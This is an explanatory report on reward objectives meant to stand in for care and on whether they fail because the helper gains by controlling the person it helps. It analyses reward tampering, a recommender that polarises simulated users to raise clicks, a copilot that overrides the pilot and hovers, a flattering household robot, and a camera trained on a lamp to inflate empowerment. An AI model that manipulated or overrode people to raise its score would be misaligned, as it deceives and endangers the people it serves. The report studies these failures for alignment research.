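# Control over the helped agent as a common cause of failure in objectives meant to stand in for care

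## Which machine objectives are meant to stand in for care?

A care proxy is a measurable objective that a designer gives a machine in place of care for someone. Training the machine requires a number, and nobody has a number for care, so the designer rewards the machine for doing well on something a computer can calculate, such as how many places a person can reach or which goal her movements point to. Researchers have proposed several such objectives. Each can fail, and the failures are similar in that the machine can often raise its score by changing the person, whether or not the change does her any good. How much this similarity explains the failures is an open question.

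In this report, the helper is the artificial agent whose objective is meant to make it act for another's benefit. The helped agent is the person or other artificial agent it is meant to benefit.

### Agents, policies and rewards

Most of the proposals come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the basic loop. An agent, which may be a robot or software, acts on its environment, meaning the system outside it. The environment returns an observation, which the agent uses to update its internal picture of the situation. Its policy, the rule that picks an action for each situation, then determines what it does next. In someone's home, the agent mostly cannot observe the person's wishes or state of health, although textbook problems often assume that the observation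 reveals everything relevant about the environment.

Reward gives the loop a direction. At each step the agent also receives a single number indicating how well it is performing. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says this signal defines the agent's goal. The learning algorithm tries out actions, compares the rewards that follow and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. This adjustment is called optimisation. Optimising harder means searching more thoroughly for the policies that score highest, including policies that no designer had in mind.

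In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For care, someone must write a rule that computes a reward from things a machine can detect, such as positions, words, or a pulse, because a machine can't detect the person's actual condition. Chatbot developers work under the same constraint. They collect people's preferences between answers, fit a model that predicts those preferences, and use the model's output as the reward. The chatbot is therefore rewarded for predicted approval, which may or may not match what is good for the user.

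Fixed objectives have a further problem that better sensors would not solve. In *Who cares about a computation?*, Spivak (2026) supposes that someone puts a computer in charge of a patient and tells it that success means detecting a heartbeat. The computer installs a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat, which keeps the objective satisfied while the patient dies. One could forbid sound generators, and Spivak allows for an extra condition of that kind. But a human carer who heard the fake heartbeat would rush to check on the patient, without having needed a complete list of conditions beforehand. Spivak argues that no particular objective covers everything a carer responds to. Spivak, a mathematician, says that he has no theory of care yet, and he bets that people will one day build machines that care. His argument concerns fixed objectives and leaves open what machines might eventually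 do.

### Care as the relief of stress

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition of care meant to hold for cells, animals and machines. It defines stress as the gap between a system's current state and its optimal state, care as "concern for stress relief", and intelligence as the degree to which a system can identify and seek that relief. On this definition, a bacterium that manages the sugar concentration around it can care about very little. A dog can care about more, though probably not about something a hundred miles away and two months in the future.

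The definition starts with a system looking after itself and extends to others through the structure of self-regulation. A system that keeps itself in order already has sensors that read its own state and a drive that corrects deviations. If the sensors begin to take in the states of others, the same drive can work on their behalf. The biological model is the gap junction, a channel that passes signals directly between the insides of neighbouring cells. A calcium spike caused by an injury doesn't indicate which cell was injured, so a cell cannot distinguish its neighbour's injury from its own, and harming the neighbour soon amounts to harming itself.

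The paper places the bodhisattva, who in Mahayana Buddhism vows to attain awakening for the sake of all sentient beings, at the far end of this expansion. It treats the vow as a design principle. Taking the vow leaves a person's powers as limited as before, but it makes the range of states that count as problems to solve unlimited.

Doctor and colleagues give engineers a quantity to reduce, which is everyone's stress. They also connect it to reinforcement learning by likening negative reward to stress and describing one system that signals its stress to a second, which acts to lower it. They do not provide a reward function, a way to measure another being's stress, or a rule for weighing one being's stress against another's. In one section, they say they will approach a mathematical representation, but neither that section nor their later chess example contains an equation, and they ran no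 experiment.

The missing measure matters because the gap depends on both a person's current state and the state it is compared with. Doctor and colleagues sometimes call the latter the optimal state and sometimes the desired state. If it is the desired state, a helper can close the gap and relieve an old woman's stress either by improving her life or by getting her to want less from it.

Later work fills in part of the scheme. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, take over the idea under the name "boundless care" and sketch a formula in which a machine gives extra weight to signals of others' distress. The formula has a variable for others' well-being, but the machine must infer its value from whatever it observes, and the sketch does not settle which observations should count. (The authors did run a test, of prompts that asked a language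 model to reflect on contemplative principles. It did not involve the formula.)

Some evidence also suggests that outward-facing sensors are not enough to produce care. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes simulations in which agents had to keep their own internal variables within bounds to survive. Agents that could observe a partner's condition, but whose own condition was unaffected by it, failed to show care. If the result generalises, observing another's condition will not lead an agent to care for them unless that condition affects what the agent is trying to regulate. In reinforcement learning, the obvious way to create this link is to include a measure of the other's condition in the reward.

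### Four measurable substitutes

Four kinds of machine objective are meant to stand in for care, each based on a different idea of what care is. The example used here is a household robot that helps an eighty-four-year-old woman who lives alone and walks with a frame.

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can determine its future states. A robot rewarded for the woman's empowerment clears the boxes out of her hallway and unlocks the garden door because she can then get to more places. It doesn't need to know where she wants to go. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed this method in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment") for cases where a person's goal is hard to guess, and they name elder care as one possible use. In more recent work, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design an objective that adds up many people's power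 over the long term and penalizes inequality among them.

A helper can also guess an agent's goal and help the agent reach it. The usual technique is inverse planning, which infers the goal that would make the agent's observed actions sensible. If the woman carries an empty cup towards the kitchen, the robot infers that she probably wants tea and moves a chair out of her way. In *Help or Hinder*, by Ullman, Baker and colleagues, the helper's reward rises with the reward it expects the other agent to get, scaled by how much the helper "cares", and falls with the cost of its own actions.

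Under inequity aversion, a helper's reward falls as the gap between its own payoff and another's grows. Suppose the robot's payoff is the number of chores it finishes and the woman's is a daily comfort score. The robot loses reward on a day when it finishes its list while she sits in a cold room. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues separate the penalty for being ahead, which they compare to guilt, from the penalty for being behind, which they compare to envy.

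A helper earns an influence reward by causally changing what another agent does. The robot estimates what the woman would have done had it acted differently, so a reminder that gets her out for a walk earns a reward, while one she ignores earns little or nothing. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this a social form of empowerment. They also acknowledge that one agent may influence another non-cooperatively. For example, a false storm warning that kept the woman indoors could earn as much as the reminder.

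The four objectives were designed for different purposes, so it would be unfair to read them all as failed theories of care. Du and colleagues did set out to assist people. Ullman and colleagues wanted to explain how human observers recognise help, and tested their model against the judgments of 20 adults who watched short videos of two agents moving around a maze. Hughes and colleagues and Jaques and colleagues wanted artificial agents to cooperate in games where selfish play ruins a shared resource. In one of these games, apples stop growing unless some players leave the orchard to clear waste. Treating these rewards as proxies for care goes beyond what their designers intended, and a failure in the old woman's house would not count against the results in the games.

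In all four objectives, the reward depends on something the machine reads or estimates about the helped agent: her options, her apparent goals, her payoff or her actions. In a chatbot, it would be her approval. The measured state is whatever the machine reads or estimates about her to determine the reward.

### Goodhart's law

Measures that describe something well often make poor targets. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

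*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The old woman's family might judge how she is by a step counter and tell the robot to raise the count.

- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for error in the measure, so her best days on record include some on which the counter misread.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, as it would if the robot had her walking ten hours a day.
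- Causal: the intervention itself breaks the link between the measure and the goal, for instance when the robot shakes the counter.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals spoils the measure, as the woman does if she tires of the reminders and clips the counter to the dog.

Spivak's sound generator falls in the causal category. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form metric manipulation, and their example is a teacher who changes the grades.

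The variants of Goodhart's law differ in how much damage they do and how they can be addressed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind with a team that drafts basketball players on height alone. It describes this kind as the easiest to handle, since one can estimate the error and correct for it. Extremal cases are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the optimisation gets stronger.

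Manheim and Garrabrant say that an inexact metric always diverges from the goal at the extreme, but the goal can lag behind the metric and still improve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines a simple model in which the metric equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large successes, the relationship reverses among the top scorers, where a higher score tends to mean a worse outcome. So it is too quick to say that every imperfect proxy fails when optimised hard. Whether optimising a proxy only brings less benefit than expected or does active harm depends on how its errors are distributed.

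Objectives meant to stand in for care have failed in practice. Du and colleagues trained a software copilot to help people land a simulated spacecraft, with a reward that included an approximation of the pilot's empowerment, a measure of control. A small weight on that term improved the landings. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because holding the craft steady in mid-air scored well on empowerment even though it kept the pilot from landing.

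In the heartbeat machine example, the sound generator tampers with a reading but leaves the patient alone. The hovering copilot is different because a care proxy measures the person's own options, goals, payoff or conduct, so a helper can improve the reading by influencing her. Shaping means raising a proxy's value by changing the helped agent's goals, beliefs or behaviour, whether or not this benefits her.

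Nobody appears to have argued that all four care proxies fail for one shared reason, though separate authors have published parts of that argument. On the common-cause view, they fail because each rewards control over the helped agent's measured state. This gives the helper an instrumental control incentive, which means that influencing that state is a means to its reward. On the proxy-specific view, each fails for its own reason. Empowerment, for example, may fail because helping one agent can disempower a bystander whom the helper was never meant to serve, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes. On the general-proxy view, the proxies fail because any imperfect measure fails under strong optimisation, whether or not it measures a person.

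## What does it mean to say they all fail for one reason?

The common-cause view combines two claims about every care proxy. The first is that the helper's decisions can change the state the proxy measures, and that this state affects the helper's reward. The second is that the proxy fails because the helper gets its reward by changing that state. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, so the two need separate tests. The first is easier to check because researchers already have a notation for the structure it describes.

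### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows what can affect what in a decision problem. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses three kinds of node. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for its reward (which the paper calls utility), and a circle for anything else that matters, such as a person's opinion. An arrow means that a change in the first node can directly change the second, except that an arrow into a square shows what information the agent has when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so a process that repeats over time needs new nodes for each step.

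One of their examples is a system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. An arrow runs from the posts to the clicks, because people click on what interests them. A longer route runs through the user's opinions, which the posts can change and which affect the clicks. The designers want the system to match posts to the user's interests. They don't want it to make the user more predictable, which could also raise clicks.

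The drawing contains no numbers, so predicting anything from it requires a function for each circle and diamond that gives its value from the nodes pointing into it, plus some chance variation. Many such models fit the same drawing. Opinions might have a large effect on clicks in one model and none in another.

### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has a reason to control something only if control would be useful and the agent is able to exert it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation but may have no way to bring it about. Another example is a lecturer who wants good test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. Student illness and attendance both affect the results, but the lecturer can influence only attendance, through that decision.

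The formal definition captures both conditions with a hypothetical. Suppose the lecture stays offline, but attendance is what it would have been with the lecture online. If the test results in this case would differ from the actual results, the decision affects results through attendance.

In general, let $U$ be the agent's total reward and $X$ the variable in question. Write $U_{X_d}$ for the reward the agent would get if it kept to its own policy while $X$ took the value that some other decision $d$ would have given it. Everitt and colleagues say that there is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some $d$ gives

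$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent knows when it decides. Side effects don't count. If every optimal policy happens to change $X$, but $X$ has no effect on the reward, there is no incentive on $X$.

Working this out requires the full model with its numbers, but one criterion needs only the diagram. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the reward. Without such a path, either the decision cannot change $X$ or $X$ cannot change the reward, so giving $X$ a different value in the hypothetical leaves the reward unchanged. To show that a path is sufficient, Carey and colleagues construct a model in which each node on the path copies the node before it, so that the reward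 depends entirely on $X$. "Admits" therefore means that at least one model fitting the diagram has the incentive, so a path does not establish that the real situation has it.

### The four proxies as diagrams

The household robot is rewarded for the old woman's empowerment, so a path runs from its decision to the layout of the house, then to what her actions can bring about, and then to the reward. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* points out that earlier assistance methods use effective empowerment, the amount of information that her actual actions carry about the state of things some steps later. This depends on how she behaves as well as on the layout, so another path runs through her habits. Empowerment in the full sense is the maximum over all the ways she could act, so it depends on her surroundings and abilities but not on her present habits.

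A robot that pursues a person's inferred goal earns reward when the world comes to match that goal. One causal path from the robot's decisions to its reward runs through her surroundings, as when it moves a chair out of her way. If the robot keeps updating its inference, a second path runs through her behaviour and then the inferred goal. This path can also include her actual goals, since they affect her behaviour. If the robot instead settles on a goal at breakfast and works towards it all day, nothing it does afterwards can change that goal, so the second path disappears.

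Under inequity aversion, the robot can reduce the inequity by changing the woman's comfort score or by changing how many chores it finishes. The second method doesn't affect her at all.

The influence reward has the simplest diagram. Every path from the robot's decision to the reward passes through her behaviour, so the robot earns none of this reward by improving her house without changing her behaviour.

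### Situation, agent and record

All four diagrams have a path through the measured state, but that path can include different things. A helper may control the helped agent's situation (such as her doors, tools or money), the agent herself (her goals, beliefs or habits), or the record of her state (such as a sensor or a stored rating). If her comfort score comes partly from a thermometer and partly from her own report, the robot could raise the score by turning up the heating, by persuading her that a cold room is pleasant, or by holding the thermometer over a kettle.

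Control of the record is the best understood of these. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination without going there, so it stops driving. The paper distinguishes this from tampering with the reward function itself, the program that turns readings into a number.

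Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that changing a user is a different problem from reward tampering. The rule that turns clicks into reward and the record of the clicks both stay the same. The recommender instead changes how the user, who is part of the environment, responds to the next post. They conclude that several remedies for reward tampering won't work here, because those remedies assume that the hidden thing being protected has no effect on what happens next, and a user's interests do have an effect.

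In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a state "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Their example is political beliefs. The woman's goals would also be delicate, unlike the position of her chair.

The boundaries are not sharp. A rating starts as the woman's opinion and ends up in a file. Praise can change both, while editing the file leaves her opinion as it was. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, warn that a person's beliefs and preferences may not separate cleanly into different nodes either.

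Even so, the distinction shows that the common-cause view is ambiguous. It could cover any control over the measured state, or only shaping, in which the helper changes the helped agent. The broad reading includes clearing the woman's hallway to raise her empowerment, which is good service. It also includes the hovering of Du and colleagues' copilot, which changed the pilot's situation without requiring any change in the pilot's goals. The narrow reading is more specific and easier to refute.

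### Fetch, Teach, Flatter and Wait

Suppose the woman gives each day a score, and the robot's reward is the change in her score. The robot can bring her reading glasses (Fetch) or show her how to get up after a fall (Teach). It can tell her she is far too steady to need her walking frame (Flatter), which pleases her and puts her at risk. It can also do nothing (Wait). The numbers are invented.

| Option | What it acts on | True benefit | Measured score |
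|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | her situation | +2 | +2 |
| Teach | the woman herself | +3 | +3 |
| Flatter | the woman herself | −1 | +4 |
| Wait | nothing | 0 | 0 |

The measure is accurate for three of the options but 5 too high for Flatter, so a helper that maximises it flatters instead of teaching, as one that cared would.

We assume that Teach and Flatter affect the score only by changing the woman. The robot's best policy is to flatter, which earns a reward of 4. If it flattered but she stayed as she would have been had it waited, the reward would be 0. Because these rewards differ, the robot has, by definition, an instrumental control incentive on her state.

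If we remove Flatter from the list, the robot teaches and gets a reward of 3, and the same substitution again gives 0. The incentive is still there, although the robot is doing what anyone would want. If we instead keep Flatter and reward the robot for true benefit, it teaches, and the comparison is again 3 against 0, so even a helper whose reward is her actual good has an instrumental control incentive on her.

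### Three strengths of the claim

The common-cause view can be held at three strengths:

- The path claim: every care proxy has a path from the helper's decision through the helped agent's measured state to the reward.
- The explanation claim: the observed failures happened because helpers used that path.
- The removal claim: without the path, the failures would not occur.

One way to test the path claim is to draw a proxy's diagram and justify each arrow. A care proxy that depended only on facts settled before the helper acted would count against the claim. The four diagrams above all support it, but the diagram of almost any useful objective would too.

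The main objection to the whole approach is that a causal path from the helper's decision, through the results for the helped agent, to the reward doesn't by itself show that an objective is flawed. Any objective that tracks the results of helping someone needs such a path, because otherwise helping would earn no reward. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. It has an incentive to change the students' beliefs, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

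Everitt and colleagues, who invented the method, say in their reward-tampering paper that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent, but never that one is present, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another. *Agent Incentives* adds that the graphical results don't help compare the strength of different incentives.

A helper's behavior can depend on the strength of its incentives. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob judges each step by the preferences he has at the time. The system's reward is -100 for the first push, because Bob still dislikes such material, and +100 for each later push. Influencing him is worthwhile for the system only if it plans at least three steps ahead. A diagram would show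 that the system can change Bob and that his preferences affect its reward, but not when changing him becomes worthwhile.

The same paper contains a harder problem for the common-cause view. Carroll and colleagues found that they could retell such an example so that the influence looked desirable, without changing the mathematics. If so, formal structure alone, however detailed, will not always be enough to tell Teach from Flatter.

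The best reply is that a path through the woman is harmless in itself, and the problem is a path that bypasses her true benefit. Adding a node for her benefit to the diagram shows the difference. When the robot's reward is her benefit, every path from her beliefs to the reward passes through that node, so the robot gains from changing her only to the extent that the change does her good. When the reward is her score, there is also a path from her beliefs to the score that bypasses her benefit, and the robot uses it when it flatters her. A caring objective would have a path through her but none that bypasses her benefit, so the amended criterion does distinguish it from the score.

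Kasirzadeh and Evans similarly treat paths that pass only through the recorded response to recommendations as intended, and paths through the user's hidden interests as undesirable. Their sorting is stricter because it would classify Teach as undesirable.

The reply requires somebody to judge the woman's benefit independently of the score. A programmer can stipulate that benefit in a simulation, but nobody can measure it in her house, and after enough flattery she might say that she is better off whether or not she is. Every imperfect proxy also has a bypass. Shaking a step counter, for example, bypasses walking by altering the record. A defender of the general-proxy view could therefore accept the whole reply and see nothing in it peculiar to care. The common-cause view is distinctive only if the bypass responsible for the failures runs through the helped agent for all four proxies. Whether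 it does depends on what helpers actually do.

### Testing for explanation and removal

*Agent Incentives* shows designers which incentives a system could have. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls that kind of analysis descriptive and proposes measuring whether an incentive changes behaviour. The claim that control over the helped agent explains why these objectives fail needs evidence that the incentive for control changes behaviour.

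*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a suitable test. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if her car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

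The test relies only on the machine's behaviour. Ward and colleagues apply it to a program that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the program, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for what it did. The equivalent for the household robot would be to guarantee that the woman is equally pleased whatever it does. If it then stops flattering her, pleasing her was the reason for the flattery. Intention in this sense has the same graphical criterion as the control incentive, but it concerns why an agent chose the policy it has.

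Kasirzadeh and Evans propose that a recommender exploits user tampering if the same learning process would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. They trained a recommender on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, in sessions of 30 recommendations. In the simulation, showing users articles from the opposing side made them more attached to their own. With left-wing users, the recommender spent most of the first quarter of a session finding out their leanings. In the second quarter, it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. This made them more likely to click on the left-wing articles that followed. The recommender treated every other type of user similarly, except the centrist.

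The second phase makes little sense unless the recommender gains from changing the user, so the path explains the behaviour here. However, the researchers had built the polarising effect into the simulation, based on studies of social media. Their result shows that a learning program can find such a path when using it is rewarded, but not how often it would be rewarded outside the simulation.

Failures that occur when the helped agent cannot change would count against the explanation claim, at least on its narrow reading. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* reports such failures. In its simulations the user and the bystander follow fixed policies, so the assistant cannot alter how either chooses, yet bystanders still lose power. The assistant does control the user's options, and its reward depends on them, so a defender of the broad reading could argue that it covers these cases. But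 the bystander's loss does not add to the assistant's reward, so it is a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car.

An experiment can test the removal claim by comparing two helpers that differ only in whether their objective includes the path. The claim gains support if only the helper with the path shows the failure, and it is wrong for that proxy if both do. The second result is a real possibility, since Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent with no incentive to control a person may still affect that person systematically while pursuing something else.

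The experimenter must also check that the redesigned helper still helps, because a robot that always waits would also avoid flattery. Suppose the old woman's robot no longer gets credit for score changes that come from changing her. Fetch still earns 2, while Teach and Flatter earn 0, so the robot fetches her glasses. She gains 2, whereas flattery would have left her 1 worse off. Teaching would have gained her 3, but the redesign removed the reward for teaching along with the reward for flattery.

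## Does rewarding a person's empowerment reward control over that person?

Empowerment is the hardest case for the common-cause view because the objective rewards the person's own control over the world. A robot would lose reward for locking the old woman in her bedroom or hiding her walking frame. It might still gain reward by changing her, depending on whether the designer measures full empowerment or effective empowerment, which reflects how she actually behaves.

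### Two ways to measure a person's control

Information theory, the mathematics of signals, treats anything that carries a message from a sender to a receiver as a channel. Empowerment, an idea from 2005, applies this to an agent and its surroundings. The agent's actions are the message, and its sensors receive the result some steps later. The inventors of the measure, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define it as the most information that the agent could send to its own sensors through the world:

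$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $A$ is the agent's action or series of actions, and $S'$ is the state it senses afterwards. The mutual information $I(A; S' \mid s)$ is the average number of bits by which learning the action reduces uncertainty about $S'$. The maximum is over every probability distribution $p(a)$ that the agent could use to choose its actions, and its value is the channel's capacity.

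The agent's habits don't affect its empowerment, because empowerment is a maximum over the ways the agent could choose its actions. Klyubin and colleagues say that measuring potential influence means disregarding what the agent actually does, as if one removed its controller and studied the "empty shell" that remains. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) likewise distinguish the distribution of actions that achieves this maximum from the one that governs the agent's behaviour. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) explain in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* that the original definition has the agent fix its whole series of actions in advance, while later versions let it respond to events along the way.

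Effective empowerment is the same mutual information, computed for the agent's actual behaviour rather than maximised over everything the agent might do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues adopted it in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) partly for convenience, since a helper can collect samples only of what a person actually does.

### Four doors

Suppose the woman's hall has four doors, each opening reliably into a different room. Her capacity is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, whether she visits every room or always goes to the kitchen.

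Her effective empowerment does depend on the habit. If she always goes to the kitchen, her location is predictable without seeing which door she picks, so her choice carries no information and her effective empowerment is 0 bits. If she divides her trips evenly between the kitchen and the bedroom, it is 1 bit. It reaches 2 bits only if she uses all four doors equally often.

If one of the four doors jams, her capacity falls to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, and a robot rewarded for her capacity earns more by freeing the door. A robot rewarded for her effective empowerment earns nothing by freeing a door she never uses. With all four doors working, however, this second robot could raise her effective empowerment from 0 to 2 bits by making her pick doors at random, for instance by unsettling her, even though she would lose her routine and gain nothing.

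The formula is conditional on the present situation, so only variation in her behavior that the situation doesn't explain adds to the score. If she goes to the kitchen every morning and the bedroom every night, and the robot can see the clock, her effective empowerment is still 0. Unexplained variation can come from confusion, or from a change in her wishes that the robot can't see, which is a good reason to use a different door.

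Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give a formula that separates these two sources. For a single choice of door it reduces to

$$I(A; S' \mid s) = I(G; S' \mid s) + I(A; S' \mid G, s),$$

where $G$ is the person's hidden goal. The first term on the right is how much an observer learns about her goal from where she ends up. The second is the influence her actions still have once the goal is known, which comes from randomness in how she acts. A woman who wants a different room each time and walks straight to it scores 2 bits, all in the first term. A woman who wanders scores 2 bits, all in the second. Effective empowerment is the total, so it can't distinguish them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call maximising this kind of information and pursuing a goal "opposite activities", since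 the former requires randomness and a rational pursuer of goals tends to avoid it.

So effective empowerment can reward shaping, whereas a robot rewarded for capacity can gain from changing what she is able to do, but not from changing what she wants or usually does. Physiotherapy that let her push open a heavy door would raise her capacity. So would new glasses under the original definition, which counts only the effects that an agent can perceive. A causal path to the reward does run through her, but the changes this reward favors are more like Teach (showing her how to get up after a fall) than Flatter.

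### Useless options

Capacity can fail as a stand-in for care even when the person does not change. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a helper maximising capacity may prefer giving a person worthless control to giving her real assistance. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three time steps, and the robot chooses between two settings. In one, she can reach any of her goals. In the other, the robot blocks all four and gives her a board of seven switches irrelevant to what she wants.

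At each step she can flip one of the seven switches or leave them alone, so she has 8 options. Over three steps that gives $8^3 = 512$ distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. When the goals are open instead, she can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. A helper that maximises capacity therefore gives her the switches.

They also describe an interface that delivers the wrong outcome for every goal. An observer can still tell which goal the person pursued, and the information stays at 0.9 bits, but her chance of success falls from 90% to zero. The equivalent in the woman's house would be swapping the rooms so that no door led where she expected. She would still have four distinct destinations and a capacity of 2 bits, and her effective empowerment wouldn't change as long as she kept choosing doors as before.

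Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed these cases to be extreme. They also generated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was scrambled. In these, the ranking by capacity agreed moderately well with the ranking by how reliably a person could attain her goals (0.58 on a scale where 1 means the same order). Capacity is therefore a passable guide in ordinary conditions, but a strong optimiser might seek out unusual ones, as the general-proxy view would predict.

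### Assistance via empowerment

Du and colleagues tested the capacity version in 2020, using estimates simple enough to compute while a program learns. In one of their illustrations, a person faces four doors and wants to go through door C. A robot that misreads her goal opens door B. A robot that raises her empowerment opens B and C. It leaves A shut because A is too small for her, and D because D leads to the same place as C.

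In the first experiment, a simulated person walked towards a goal on a grid but couldn't move the heavy blocks in her way. The robot could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. To estimate her empowerment, it assumed she could step into any free neighbouring square, sampled 1,000 possible futures, and counted the distinct arrangements in which she and the blocks ended up. The estimate did not use her actual policy.

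When four blocks hemmed the person in at the centre of the grid, the empowerment robot got her to the goal in all 100 trials. A robot that inferred her goal from two candidates, one of them correct, also succeeded every time and was faster, averaging 2.57 steps to the empowerment robot's 4.8. But when the inferring robot treated every square as a possible goal, its success rate fell to 50%. It sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then stood beside the block, which gave the robot no further clue about her goal.

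In the second experiment, the spacecraft game, the copilot estimated empowerment from how widely the end points of ten random flights from each position varied, so the estimate again didn't depend on the pilot's habits. Twenty people each flew 50 attempts with this copilot and 50 with an ordinary one. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other. On a seven-point scale, they rated their own control at 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

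The copilot's hovering fits the definition of capacity, because a craft has many more possible futures when it is stable in mid-air than after it has landed.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, recently applied the capacity version to simulated agents that help one another. They joined two motorised pendulums with an elastic tendon and had one maximise the other's capacity to control its own angle. The helped pendulum then swung upright with motors too weak to manage it alone. In a simulated flock of 100, where 99 agents maximised the empowerment of a single leader, the 99 lined up with each other and the leader moved against them. Its empowerment rose because the rest gave up their own freedom of direction. (An influence reward measures roughly the same quantity in the reverse direction, from the helper's actions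 to the other agent's behaviour.)

### Learning from the person's actual behaviour

Myers and colleagues wanted a method that would work in larger environments, where random futures are a poor guide. Their helper learns to predict the future both with and without taking the person's current action into account. It earns reward when including the action makes the prediction more accurate, because the action has then made a difference. The reward adds up over time, so the helper also gains by bringing the person to situations where her later actions will matter.

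Here the estimate does depend on the person's policy, because the helper learns from what she does. Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the person's average reward. The proof assumes that she chooses better actions more often than worse ones, that every state is reachable, and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption fails if, for example, she only ever wants to be in the kitchen.

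They tested the method in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players took the person's place. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with their helper, 69 with a helper that acted at random, and 5 with the method of Du and colleagues. Their helper also came first in the other two kitchens. These scores show that their method can estimate something useful from behaviour alone, but not that effective empowerment is a better objective than capacity, because the older method's crude estimates may account for much of its poor performance.

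An imitation of a player has no beliefs or wishes for the helper to influence. Its actions still depend on the situation, so a helper could in principle raise its own reward by steering the imitation into situations where it acts erratically. If this happened in the kitchens, it didn't cancel out the help, since the teams cooked more. The helper would have more ways to make a real person act erratically, because a person can also learn and lose habits. Myers and colleagues did not test their method on people.

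Myers and colleagues do warn of two other ways that rewarding empowerment could go wrong. One is reward hacking, meaning a high score obtained without the intended result, which they think is possible if a helper can restrict the information in its own observations. For instance, a household robot might point its camera only at a lamp controlled by the woman it helps, so that everything it saw depended on her. The other is that empowerment may conflict with what someone wants. A family that has a child can travel to far fewer places on holiday, and Myers and colleagues don't want a helper to stand in the way of having children for that reason.

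### Completing the code that anyone could predict

Several of the same researchers then applied effective empowerment to language models that suggest code, in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025). They observe that a programmer typing routine code has little empowerment, because anyone could guess the next line. An assistant can write that part and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make, so that what the programmer types next makes a difference.

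To build the training data, they take a finished program and cut it off at a random point. A language model then estimates how likely the rest of the text is, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation that satisfies

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{continuation} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta,$$

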